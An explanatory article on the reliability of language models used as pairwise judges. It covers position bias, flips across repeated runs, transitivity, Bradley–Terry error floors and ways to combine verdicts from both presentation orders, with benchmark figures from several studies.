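# Language models as judges of text preference: inconsistent comparisons and their effect on reliability

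## What a model judge does and what it means for one to be consistent

A model judge is a language model (a text-generating system such as ChatGPT or Claude) that assesses texts, usually ones written by other language models. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and decides which answer is better or declares a tie. Developers and researchers rely on model judges where no answer key exists. A short program can check a multiple-choice answer, but it cannot determine which of two travel essays a reader would prefer, and human readers are slow and expensive. Model judges are fast and cheap, but the same judge often gives contradictory verdicts.

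### One comparison

An example from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, shows the whole procedure. Two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna-13B, answer a question about norms of business etiquette in Japan, each with a list of seven points. Both lists cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-3.5 adds dress code and learning a few phrases of Japanese, while Vicuna adds the formality of meetings and the indirect style of conversation.

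The judge is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Under the study's default instruction, it must act impartially and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, while disregarding the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It must write a short explanation and then end with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

With GPT-3.5's list in first place, GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5, on the ground that this answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. With Vicuna's list in first place, GPT-4 chose Vicuna, on the same ground. (Both lists, again, have seven points.)

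### How the practice began and where verdicts go

On 30 March 2023 the academic group LMSYS released the chatbot Vicuna. In the announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS used GPT-4's judgments to estimate that the chatbot had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and described the exercise in a footnote as "fun and non-scientific". In June, Zheng and colleagues extended that work into a paper. They gave the method its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge (LLM means large language model), and tested it against human votes. By 22 June LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed GPT-4's grades beside human votes in a public ranking of chatbots.

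Model rankings remain the most visible use of judges. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, for instance, rates models on work tasks from 44 occupations by blind pairwise comparison. A system can also generate several responses and have a judge select the best one while the user waits, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

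Verdicts can also serve as preference labels in training. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about audio produces several lines of reasoning for one problem, and a copy of the same model compares them in pairs. Each line's average result against the others becomes part of its reward.

### Four kinds of consistency

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes a single judging trial as a question, two responses, a prompt template and a group of settings. The settings include the choice of judge, the order of the responses and the temperature, which controls how random the judge's word choices are. All of these can affect the verdict, but only the question and the responses should. A consistency test therefore changes something that should make no difference, or asks for several verdicts that should be compatible, and checks for conflicts.

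Swapping the two texts tests consistency across order. Feng and colleagues write the verdict as a number, $J(Q, A_1, A_2)$, which equals 1 if the judge favours $A_1$, −1 if it favours $A_2$ and 0 for a tie. A judge that ignores order satisfies

$$J(Q, A_1, A_2) = -J(Q, A_2, A_1).$$

An order flip is any change in which text the judge prefers when the two are shown in the opposite order, including a change from a win to a tie. Order flips differ from position bias, which is a systematic lean towards the first or second slot. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, never calls a tie, and flips on 20 of them. If it picks the first-shown text both times in ten of those pairs and the second-shown text both times in the other ten, each slot wins 100 of the 200 verdicts and there is no position bias. If it picks the first-shown text both times in all 20, the first slot wins 120 verdicts.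 *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) therefore defines the two separately. It measures bias as the distance between the first slot's win rate and one half, which is 0.10 in the second case.

Running the identical prompt again tests consistency across repeats. A language model normally draws each word at random from a range of probable ones, so two runs can end in different verdicts. A temperature of zero takes out the deliberate randomness, though Yagubyan notes that the way a provider's servers batch requests and round numbers may still vary the output. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most frequent verdict:

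$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

If 50 runs give 40 verdicts for A, seven for B and three ties, 20% of the verdicts differ from the most common one. This random variation also affects tests of whether presentation order matters. When a judge sees a pair once in each order and changes its verdict, the cause may be the order or chance, and one swap is not enough to tell which. The measure that Feng and colleagues use counts changes from both causes together.

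A judge can also score each text alone, which *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls point-wise judgment, as opposed to pair-wise. A judge's scores can conflict with its comparisons, as when it gives A a 4 and B a 3 on a five-point scale but picks B when the two are side by side. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls this score-comparison inconsistency. A judge that gives both texts a 4 and still picks a winner is harder to interpret. Whole-number scores hide small differences (a 4.4 and a 3.6 both round to 4), so the comparison may reflect a real difference, or the judge may be choosing between equals. Yagubyan averages 50 scores for each text to see whether a gap emerges.

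A judge is transitive over a set of three or more texts if, whenever it puts A over B and B over C, it also puts A over C. If it puts C over A instead, the verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three. A judge can produce a cycle without any order flips or repeat flips. For example, it might favour A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for completeness, and do so every time. Feng and colleagues use the term situational preference for verdicts that lack one steady standard across pairs.

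*TrustJudge* also counts it as a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that this pattern can be sensible. Suppose a judge calls a tie whenever two texts differ by less than half a point of quality, and three texts score 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third differ by 0.8, so the judge is applying its rule correctly when it prefers the first. The same rule cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

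### How much inconsistency to expect

Some conflict between verdicts is what one would expect from any noisy judge, and the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives a way to say how much. It assigns each text $i$ one score, $\theta_i$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

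Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted odds, so analysts have to choose where to fix the scale. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 Elo points. The Elo formula, also used in chess, is the same one in different units, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

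Take three texts with scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. A leads B by 1.1, so A wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.1})$, or about 75%. B beats C with the same probability. A leads C by 2.2 and wins about 90% of the time. (The odds multiply: three to one, twice over, makes nine to one.)

A judge that follows this model exactly will still sometimes contradict itself. Two independent runs on A and B disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. One verdict on each of the three pairs produces a cycle about 11% of the time. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, and the reverse cycle has probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90. With three equally good texts, the chance of a cycle rises to 25%. A single cycle, or a single changed verdict on a repeated comparison, is therefore weak evidence that a judge lacks a stable standard, because a judge with a stable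 standard and some noise can produce either.

Brocai and Becker use the model to argue that flips between texts with close scores are expected noise, which averages out over many comparisons, and that flips across a wide quality gap are the real sign of a faulty judge. Reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood (a measure of how well the scores account for the verdicts) by exactly the difference between the two texts' scores, so a reversal between texts 3 points apart changes it 15 times as much as one between texts 0.2 apart.

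This seems right for repeat flips. Position bias fits the argument less well, because the formula has no term for order and a preference for one slot is not random. The bias cancels only if each text in a pair appears in both slots, as Brocai and Becker do in their own tests.

### A consistent judge can be wrong

A judge that always picks the longer text passes every test above, but it is wrong whenever the shorter text is better. It picks the same text when the order is swapped or the comparison is repeated. If it scores texts by counting words, its scores always match its comparisons. Its preferences cannot form a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C.

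Zheng and colleagues gave model judges two explanations of the central dogma of molecular biology, identical except that one listed the dogma's two steps twice, in slightly different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded version, citing its detail. GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the shorter version.

A judge that passes one test of consistency may still fail another. Norman and colleagues describe a judge that always picks whichever text comes first. It gives the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated in the same order, but picks the other text in every pair when the order is reversed.

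Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge whose verdict never changes to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They argue that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change when an edit alters that quality. In one of their examples from scientific writing, the judge's task is to spot claims that go beyond their evidence, so its verdict should change when a method that "may improve performance in this basin" is instead said to improve performance in all basins. They prove that the two properties are independent, so consistent verdicts across swaps and repeats don't show that a judge responds to what it is supposed to assess. Zheng and colleagues had already warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy", after finding that worked examples in the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent.

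### An inconsistent judge must be wrong somewhere

Inconsistent answers, however, can't all be correct. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this reasoning for tasks in which nobody can check the answers. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. At least one of those forecasts is wrong, even if we can't tell which.

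The same reasoning puts a floor under a judge's error rate. Assume that each pair has one correct verdict. If the judge gives different verdicts in the two orders, at most one of them is correct. Now let it compare 100 pairs in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts, and let 25 of the pairs flip. Those 25 pairs contain at least 25 wrong verdicts, and 25 out of 200 is 12.5%. In general, if $f$ is the rate of order flips and $e$ is the error rate over both orders,

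$$e \geq \frac{f}{2}.$$

This figure is only the minimum error rate. If the judge is right on all 75 remaining pairs and never calls a tie, its error rate is exactly 12.5%. If it is wrong on all of them, the rate is 87.5%, though the flip rate is the same. A new prompt that reduces flips from 25% to 10% lowers the minimum to 5%, but the error rate itself could stay the same or rise. The minimum is also an average over the two orders. Someone who shows each pair only once might happen to use the better order every time and get a lower error rate, but if the order is random for each pair, the expected error at a 25% flip rate is still at least 12.5%.

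Similar counting gives a minimum number of errors for repeats and cycles. When one prompt is run repeatedly, the correct verdict can appear no more often than the most frequent one, so the error rate on that pair is at least Yagubyan's flip rate (at least ten wrong verdicts out of 50 in the example above). If a true ranking exists, at least one of the three verdicts in a cycle is wrong.

Sometimes it is possible to see which side of a conflict is wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the total price when a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. On its own, GPT-4 correctly answered $280. When it judged two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer accurate. One could defend choosing $295 because it is closer to the right total, but the reason GPT-4 gave is false.

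### When nobody can say which verdict is correct

The floor depends on the assumption that a correct verdict exists, which Fluri and colleagues state openly, though they allow that it may be unknown. The assumption is safe when the question is the price of ten books, but much less safe when the judge is comparing two lists about Japanese etiquette. The judge's instruction for comparing the lists named six qualities without giving them weights, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. A reader who wonders what to wear could reasonably choose a different list from one who worries about conversation.

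Human ratings are an imperfect check on a model judge. Feng and colleagues note that annotators disagree with one another, overlook small errors in long answers, and tend to favour answers that confirm their own false beliefs. Human ratings can also measure the wrong thing. Brocai and Becker use teachers' ratings of how easy a text is to understand, but note that these do not measure how well students understand it. Chen and colleagues found that rules based only on surface form reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the question set built by Zheng and colleagues, so a judge could agree with people fairly often without assessing the substance of the answers at all.

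One can define the correct verdict as the majority choice of some group of readers. The floor then holds again, but a 51–49 split is treated the same as a 99–1 split. Alternatively, one can treat the target as a proportion. If 60% of readers favour A, a judge that picks A in 60% of its runs and B in the rest matches the readers exactly, and its repeat flip rate is 40%. Under this definition, a repeat flip need not be an error. An order flip is still a defect when the order itself causes it, because a text's position in the prompt is not part of its quality.

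## Showing each pair in both orders

The usual defence against position bias is to show the judge text A followed by text B, then text B followed by text A, and combine the two verdicts. Most prompts call whichever text comes first "Assistant A", so an answer of "A" in the second run is a vote for text B, and the evaluator has to translate it back before comparing the runs. There are several ways to combine the verdicts, which differ in cost and in how they treat close calls.

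### How order changes a verdict

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model describes what order does. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each judge one extra number for its lean towards a slot. Let $d$ be the quality gap between A and B as this judge scores them, and let $b$ be its lean towards the text shown first. The log-odds that the judge picks A (the natural logarithm of the odds) are then

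$$d + b \text{ when A comes first}, \qquad d - b \text{ when A comes second.}$$

A negative $b$ means that the judge leans towards the text shown second.

Suppose $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. When A comes first, the log-odds are 1.5 and the judge picks A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or 82%. When A comes second, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability drops to 38%. An unbiased judge with the same $d$ would pick A 62% of the time in either order. So the biased judge will probably choose A when A comes first and B when B comes first, even though A is better by its own standard. The more likely verdict changes with the order whenever $|d| < |b|$, which is why close pairs flip most.

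Because verdicts are also noisy, flips become gradually less common as the gap grows. With $b = 1$, two actual verdicts, one from each order, conflict 58% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 29% at a gap of 2 and 5% at a gap of 4. Much of this conflict comes from noise, since verdicts at a gap of 0.5 would conflict 47% of the time even without bias.

Showing a pair in only one order can't separate the gap $d$ from the bias $b$. Log-odds of 1.5 could come from $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, or from $d = 1.5$ and no bias. With both orders, the average of the two log-odds gives $d$ and half their difference gives $b$. Counts of which slot wins have the same problem when each pair is shown in only one order. Yagubyan reports that the first-shown answer won the majority of runs on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. Chance could easily produce a split as uneven as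 the 17, but not the 21, and even the 21 measures bias only if the better answers were not mostly in the first slot.

### Ways to combine the two runs

The table applies four methods to the example above, where the judge's own preference for A, without bias, is 62%.

| Method | Calls per pair | What the evaluator needs | Result when $d = 0.5$, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a conflict a tie | 2 | Verdicts | A wins 31%, B wins 11%, tie 58% |
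| Average the probabilities | 2 | Probabilities | 60% for A |
| Average the log-odds | 2 | Probabilities | 62% for A |
| Pick one order at random | 1 | A verdict | A wins 60% of the time |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie when the two orders produce conflicting verdicts. This rule works with any judge because it needs only the final answers, and it names a winner only when both verdicts agree. But a tie recorded this way can mean either that the texts are about equally good or that the judge's position bias outweighed a real difference in quality. Anyone who uses the rule should keep both raw verdicts, since the combined record doesn't show which case it was.

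Averaging the judge's preference across both orders requires more information than one sampled letter from each. Some providers return the probability of each possible next word, so an evaluator can see how likely the judge was to answer "A". Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They also call the judge twice in each order to reduce random variation between calls, for a total of four calls per comparison.

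Cai and colleagues prove that, under the model, averaging the probabilities always keeps the right winner but pulls the result towards 50%. They also show that the averaged probabilities generally don't fit a single set of scores. Suppose A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, again with $b = 1$. Averaging gives a lead of 1.67 for each pair, which implies that A leads C by 3.34, but averaging the two orders of A against C gives 3.58. The discrepancy is small here and grows with the bias.

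Averaging the log-odds removes $b$ exactly and takes the same amount of computation. However, a tiny error in a probability near 0 or 1 can outweigh everything else in the average, because log-odds change quickly there. A probability of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and one of 99.9% to 6.9.

Showing each pair in one randomly chosen order takes half as many judge calls as showing it in both. Over many questions, neither model gains an advantage from its position, and the expected win rate is the same as when the probabilities from the two orders are averaged. Each single verdict is still biased, so the method is much better suited to estimating a win rate over a large question set than to deciding about one pair. If questions are plentiful and differ a lot, it may even be the better use of a fixed number of calls, because the second call can go to a new question.

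We can also estimate $b$ without showing every pair twice. If the judge compares three texts in a ring, with A shown before B, B before C, and C before A, then adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves $3b$. Cai and colleagues work out which sets of comparisons allow this. A leaderboard that compares every model with a single baseline, and always puts the baseline in the same slot, does not. It contains no rings, so the advantage of the slot can't be told apart from the strength of the baseline.

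To test the approach, they took five judges with high flip rates and kept only 5% of the swapped copies, or about 1.05 calls per pair. Rankings that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human votes, while those that estimated $b$ stayed stable. The method assumes that a judge's lean is the same for every pair, but a moderate violation has a limited effect. In a simulation where the lean varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, the agreement between estimated and true rankings (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.98 to 0.93.

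### How often judges flip

The most systematic figures come from Sage, a test suite that Feng and colleagues published in December 2025. Its 650 questions come from the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2 and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which makes 15 pairs. A judge compares every pair in both orders, for a total of 19,500 verdicts in a full run.

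Each question comes with two sets of six answers. In the easy set, each answer comes from a different model, and the models range widely in strength, from Gemini-2.5-Pro to the tiny Llama-3.2-1B. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so the answers are closer in quality, as in training, where a judge has to choose between several attempts by one model. Feng and colleagues confirmed the difference. Scores from a reward model varied less within the hard set, and graduate-level researchers needed 10.4 minutes per comparison on it, compared with 7.3 on the easy set.

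The measure is called intra-pair instability. In the notation of the previous section, for a question $Q$ with six answers it is

$$\text{IPI}(Q) = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[J(Q, A_i, A_j) \neq -J(Q, A_j, A_i)\right],$$

which is the share of the 15 pairs that show an order flip. A judge's overall score is the average over all 650 questions, and lower is better.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
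|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.098 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.126 | 0.388 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.115 | 0.396 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.162 | 0.413 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.157 | 0.467 |
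| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.221 | 0.573 |

Every judge flipped more on the hard set, and for most of them the rate roughly tripled, as the model with $d$ and $b$ predicts. Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 fail to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That matches Gemini-2.5-Pro's flip rate, but GPT-5-Chat flipped on 43.6% of the hard pairs. If every pair has one correct verdict, a judge's error rate is at least half its flip rate, so at least 12.5% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts on the hard set were wrong, and at least 21.8% of GPT-5-Chat's.

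Larger or newer judges are not necessarily more stable. On the hard set, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was more stable than the 30-billion-parameter model in the same family and GPT-5-Chat. Stability also depends on the kind of question. GPT-5-Chat flipped on 29% of hard pairs about mathematics or safety, but on 57% of those testing precise instruction-following.

When Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write the hard set's answers instead of Gemini-2.5-Flash, the score of Qwen3-4B, the one judge they reported for this check, barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.386. This suggests that the set isn't difficult just because of some quirk in Gemini-2.5-Flash's writing. Feng and colleagues didn't report the same check for the Gemini judges, which might have an advantage on answers from their own family. But those judges also lead on the easy set, where four of the six answers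 come from other families.

The scores mix bias with noise because the judges ran at their default temperatures. Individual verdicts could be noisy even though ten complete runs of Qwen3-4B gave almost identical totals, since a judge that tossed a coin for each of the 9,750 pairs would also get a steady total, close to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's 0.502 on the hard set is about what guessing would give, although a strongly biased judge could get the same score.

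A flip rate above two-thirds shows that order affected the judge's verdicts. If order made no difference, the two runs would be two draws from the same three possible outcomes (A, B or tie), and they would disagree at most two-thirds of the time. In a pilot on 1,120 pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded that limit, flipping on 76.2%. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite flipped on 25.3%, which noise alone could explain.

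Among the 13 judges, those with lower instability tended to make fewer errors on questions with known answers. The rank correlation between instability and error rate was 0.89. Low instability does not guarantee accuracy, however, because a judge that called every pair a tie would have an instability of zero.

Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students on a sample of 50 questions. The students scored 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set, both worse than Gemini-2.5-Pro. The comparison is a little unfair to the students because their scores include ordinary disagreement between readers. The study gave the two orders of each pair to different people to stop them from remembering their earlier answers.

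### Which slot judges prefer

Sage counts flips but doesn't show which position the judge favored. Showing this requires separate counts of the pairs where the judge both times chose whichever text came first and the pairs where it both times chose whichever came second.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) report these counts for three judges that compared 1,000 pairs of machine-written summaries of news articles from the SummEval dataset. The judges ran at temperature zero and had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimated each judge's lean with a version of the log-odds model that allows for ties. Their bias parameter is half of $b$, so the last column doubles it.

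| Judge | Flips in 1,000 pairs | First-shown text both times | Second-shown text both times | Other flips | Estimated $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −4.70 |

All three leaned towards the second slot, but by very different amounts. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the range of plausible estimates includes zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on nine pairs out of ten. With $b = -4.7$, it would choose the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time. (The other flips are pairs where the judge named a winner in one order and a tie in the other.)

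I would treat the estimates of $b$ as approximate.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated judge with a known bias of 2.0 on their scale. The method estimated the bias at 1.40, so it can understate a strong bias. The raw counts don't depend on the method, and they clearly show that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini are biased.

The direction of a model's lean can change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot by ten to one on these summaries, but on Yagubyan's questions the first answer shown usually won. The prompts also differed, and quality may account for part of Yagubyan's count. Still, an evaluator shouldn't subtract a $b$ measured on one task from results on another.

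In a wider check, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of questions with human votes, showing each pair in both orders. The estimated lean varied in size and direction between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was again among the five judges with the highest flip rates, this time on chatbot answers, so its high flip rate wasn't peculiar to the news summaries.

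The newer judges in these two studies are mostly small, cheap models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the strongest judges in Sage date from 2025. None of these figures is the flip rate of a flagship model from late 2026. Measuring that rate is not expensive, since a full Sage run costs under $7 with a model priced at $0.15 per million input tokens, and the cost rises in proportion to the model's price.

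### Causes, and attempts to remove the bias

The log-odds model describes the effect of a lean but not its cause. The lean may come partly from how language models process text. In most of them, the internal representation of each word depends on the words before it but not on those after it. The first text can therefore affect how the model represents the second, but not the reverse. The second text is also closer to the verdict, and models encode the distance between words. Either asymmetry could make a judge favor one slot, but neither predicts which one. Judges with broadly similar designs lean in opposite directions, so training presumably matters too.

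Some apparent position bias may be a preference for a letter. In the prompt that Zhang and colleagues used, the first summary is always "Assistant A" and the second always "Assistant B", so a judge that tends to answer "B" would produce the same counts as one that favours the second slot. Swapping the texts while leaving the labels in place cancels both effects, but telling them apart would require swapping the labels separately.

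Telling the judge to ignore the order, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests, is the easiest remedy, but it isn't reliable. GPT-4 had such an instruction when it chose whichever list of etiquette tips came first. Allowing ties can increase position bias, as Xu and colleagues found with their judges.

A more ambitious option is to train the judge. Feng and colleagues compared six models fine-tuned for judging (trained further on examples of preferences) with the general models they started from. On the hard set, five of the six flipped less than their starting model. M-Prometheus-7B improved the most, from 0.815 to 0.528, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B reached the lowest rate, 0.440. JudgeLRM-3B flipped more than its starting model, 0.757 compared with 0.687, which Feng and colleagues attribute to biases in its training data.

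Even the best of these small judges flipped far more often than Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had no such specialised training. The comparison also doesn't show whether fine-tuning reduced a judge's lean or made it better at telling answers apart, which increases $d$ and reduces flips even if the lean is unchanged. Developers can target order more directly, for instance by rewarding a judge during training when it picks the same answer in both orders. The lean matters outside evaluation too, since a judge that labels training data passes its lean on to the labels. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the drawbacks of using AI models to provide rewards.

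### When swapping fails

Swapping the order works well when the position bias is small compared with the typical quality gap. When the bias is much larger than the gap, the average over the two orders is close to 50% even if one text is clearly better. For example, an unbiased judge would pick A 88% of the time in a pair with a gap of 2. A judge with $b = -4.7$, the estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5, picks A 6% of the time when A comes first and 99.9% of the time when A comes second. The average is 53%, which is free of position bias but barely distinguishable from a coin toss.

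Counting conflicting verdicts as ties would leave such a judge without a winner on most pairs. On the 1,000 pairs of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have a winner on at most 92. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders would in theory recover the gap between the texts, but only if the evaluator could measure probabilities near 0 and 1 very precisely and the judge's lean toward one position were the same in both orders.

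Xu and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave it three models' answers to each instruction and checked whether its preference between any two answers reversed when their order was swapped. At least one of the three preferences reversed for more than 96% of instructions. The figure would have been 87.5% if each preference had reversed at random half the time, so the judge was less consistent than random guessing. After averaging, many of its preferences were close to 50%. GPT-4-Turbo had a weaker position bias, and its averaged preferences mostly still clearly favored one answer. Compared with using a single random order, swapping also gave GPT-4-Turbo fewer cycles, but gave GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more.

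A pilot run in both orders will reveal this problem before a larger evaluation. If most pairs flip and nearly all the flips favour the same slot, a different judge or prompt is likely to help more than further averaging. The pilot won't reveal a preference for long answers, or any other preference that stays with the text when the order changes, because such preferences are part of $d$.

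## Asking the same question more than once, and asking several judges

Showing a pair in both orders cancels a judge's bias towards one position, but each verdict still depends partly on chance. An evaluator can run the same comparison several times and take the most frequent verdict, or use several models as judges. Repetition reduces errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that recur in every run, many of which different judges share.

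### Why an identical prompt can give different verdicts

The software draws each token (a word or part of a word) of a judge's answer at random, using probabilities that the model assigns. If a judge answers with a single letter and gives "A" 70% and "B" 30%, about three runs in ten will favour B. The temperature, $T$, changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5 the 70–30 split becomes 84–16, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. When the judge writes an explanation first, chance affects every word, and an early remark about clarity instead of accuracy can change the verdict.

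Even at temperature zero, identical prompts often produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer can get 0 for $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ but 0.1 for $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet, but this changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally probable.

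Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With modified software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the modification increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. A judge that answers with one letter can vary only if A and B are almost equally likely, but a judge that writes a long explanation will probably encounter several such near-ties before its verdict.

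### How often verdicts change

In an experiment published in June 2026, Yagubyan repeated each comparison far more often than most experiments do. The experiment used 29 questions in ten categories, and each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1.

The flip rate, the share of verdicts on a question that differed from the most frequent one, averaged 13.6% and was similar for the two judges (13.3% and 13.9%). It varied much more between questions. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions, or 28% of the set. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent verdict was a tie. Both judges were consistent on knowledge and role-play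 questions, and most of the inconsistency was in coding, writing and reasoning.

Two new runs of the same judge disagree more often than the flip rate might suggest, because either run can give the unusual answer. Based on the rates for each question, two runs would disagree about 18% of the time for either judge.

At temperature zero, with ten runs per question, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but answer order could also have caused them. The protocol randomises the order of the two answers from run to run. If the runs at temperature zero did this too, a deterministic judge that always chose whichever answer came first would pick each text about half the time, giving a flip rate close to 50%. GPT-4.1-mini reached that rate on one question.

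The study's flip rates therefore mix repeat flips with order flips. In the earlier example, the quality gap was 0.5 and the judge had a lean of 1 towards the first slot. If every run used the same order, the judge's flip rate would be 18% in one order and 38% in the other, or 28% on average. If the order were random for each run, the flip rate would be 40%.

The paper also uses "A" in two senses. In one table it means the answer shown first, but in the description of the data it means GPT-4o-mini's answer. The second meaning fits the results much better. The order was randomised, so if "A" meant the first slot, a judge that clearly preferred one answer would choose "A" in about half its runs, and questions with an obvious winner would have flip rates near 50%. Many of them have a rate of zero. If "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer, then GPT-4o-mini preferred its own model's answer on the 21 questions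 where it mostly chose "A", perhaps because that answer was better. Those questions are not evidence that it leaned towards the first slot, as the paper concludes, or that its lean changes direction between tasks.

The study is small, and both judges are older, inexpensive models from one company. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers (their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10), which raises the flip rate.

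Models from other developers are not obviously more consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of pairs. For GPT-4o-mini on Yagubyan's questions, the figure would be about 73%.

### Changing the wording

Yagubyan also tested both judges on ten of the questions with a second prompt, running each version 20 times. The most frequent verdict changed in five of the 20 question-judge pairs, and the flip rate changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points.

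The paper calls the two prompts semantically equivalent, but the second also tells the judge to think step by step, so the comparison tests more than wording. Chance may also explain some of the changes. If a judge picks one text 55% of the time, two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt will have different winners about 29% of the time.

Feng and colleagues tried several prompts with Qwen3-4B and found that its overall consistency scores barely changed. The two results are compatible, because a judge can flip on the same number of pairs under two prompts while choosing different winners. For a single important comparison, it makes sense to try a second wording. The wording may matter less with stronger judges, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found to be more stable across prompts.

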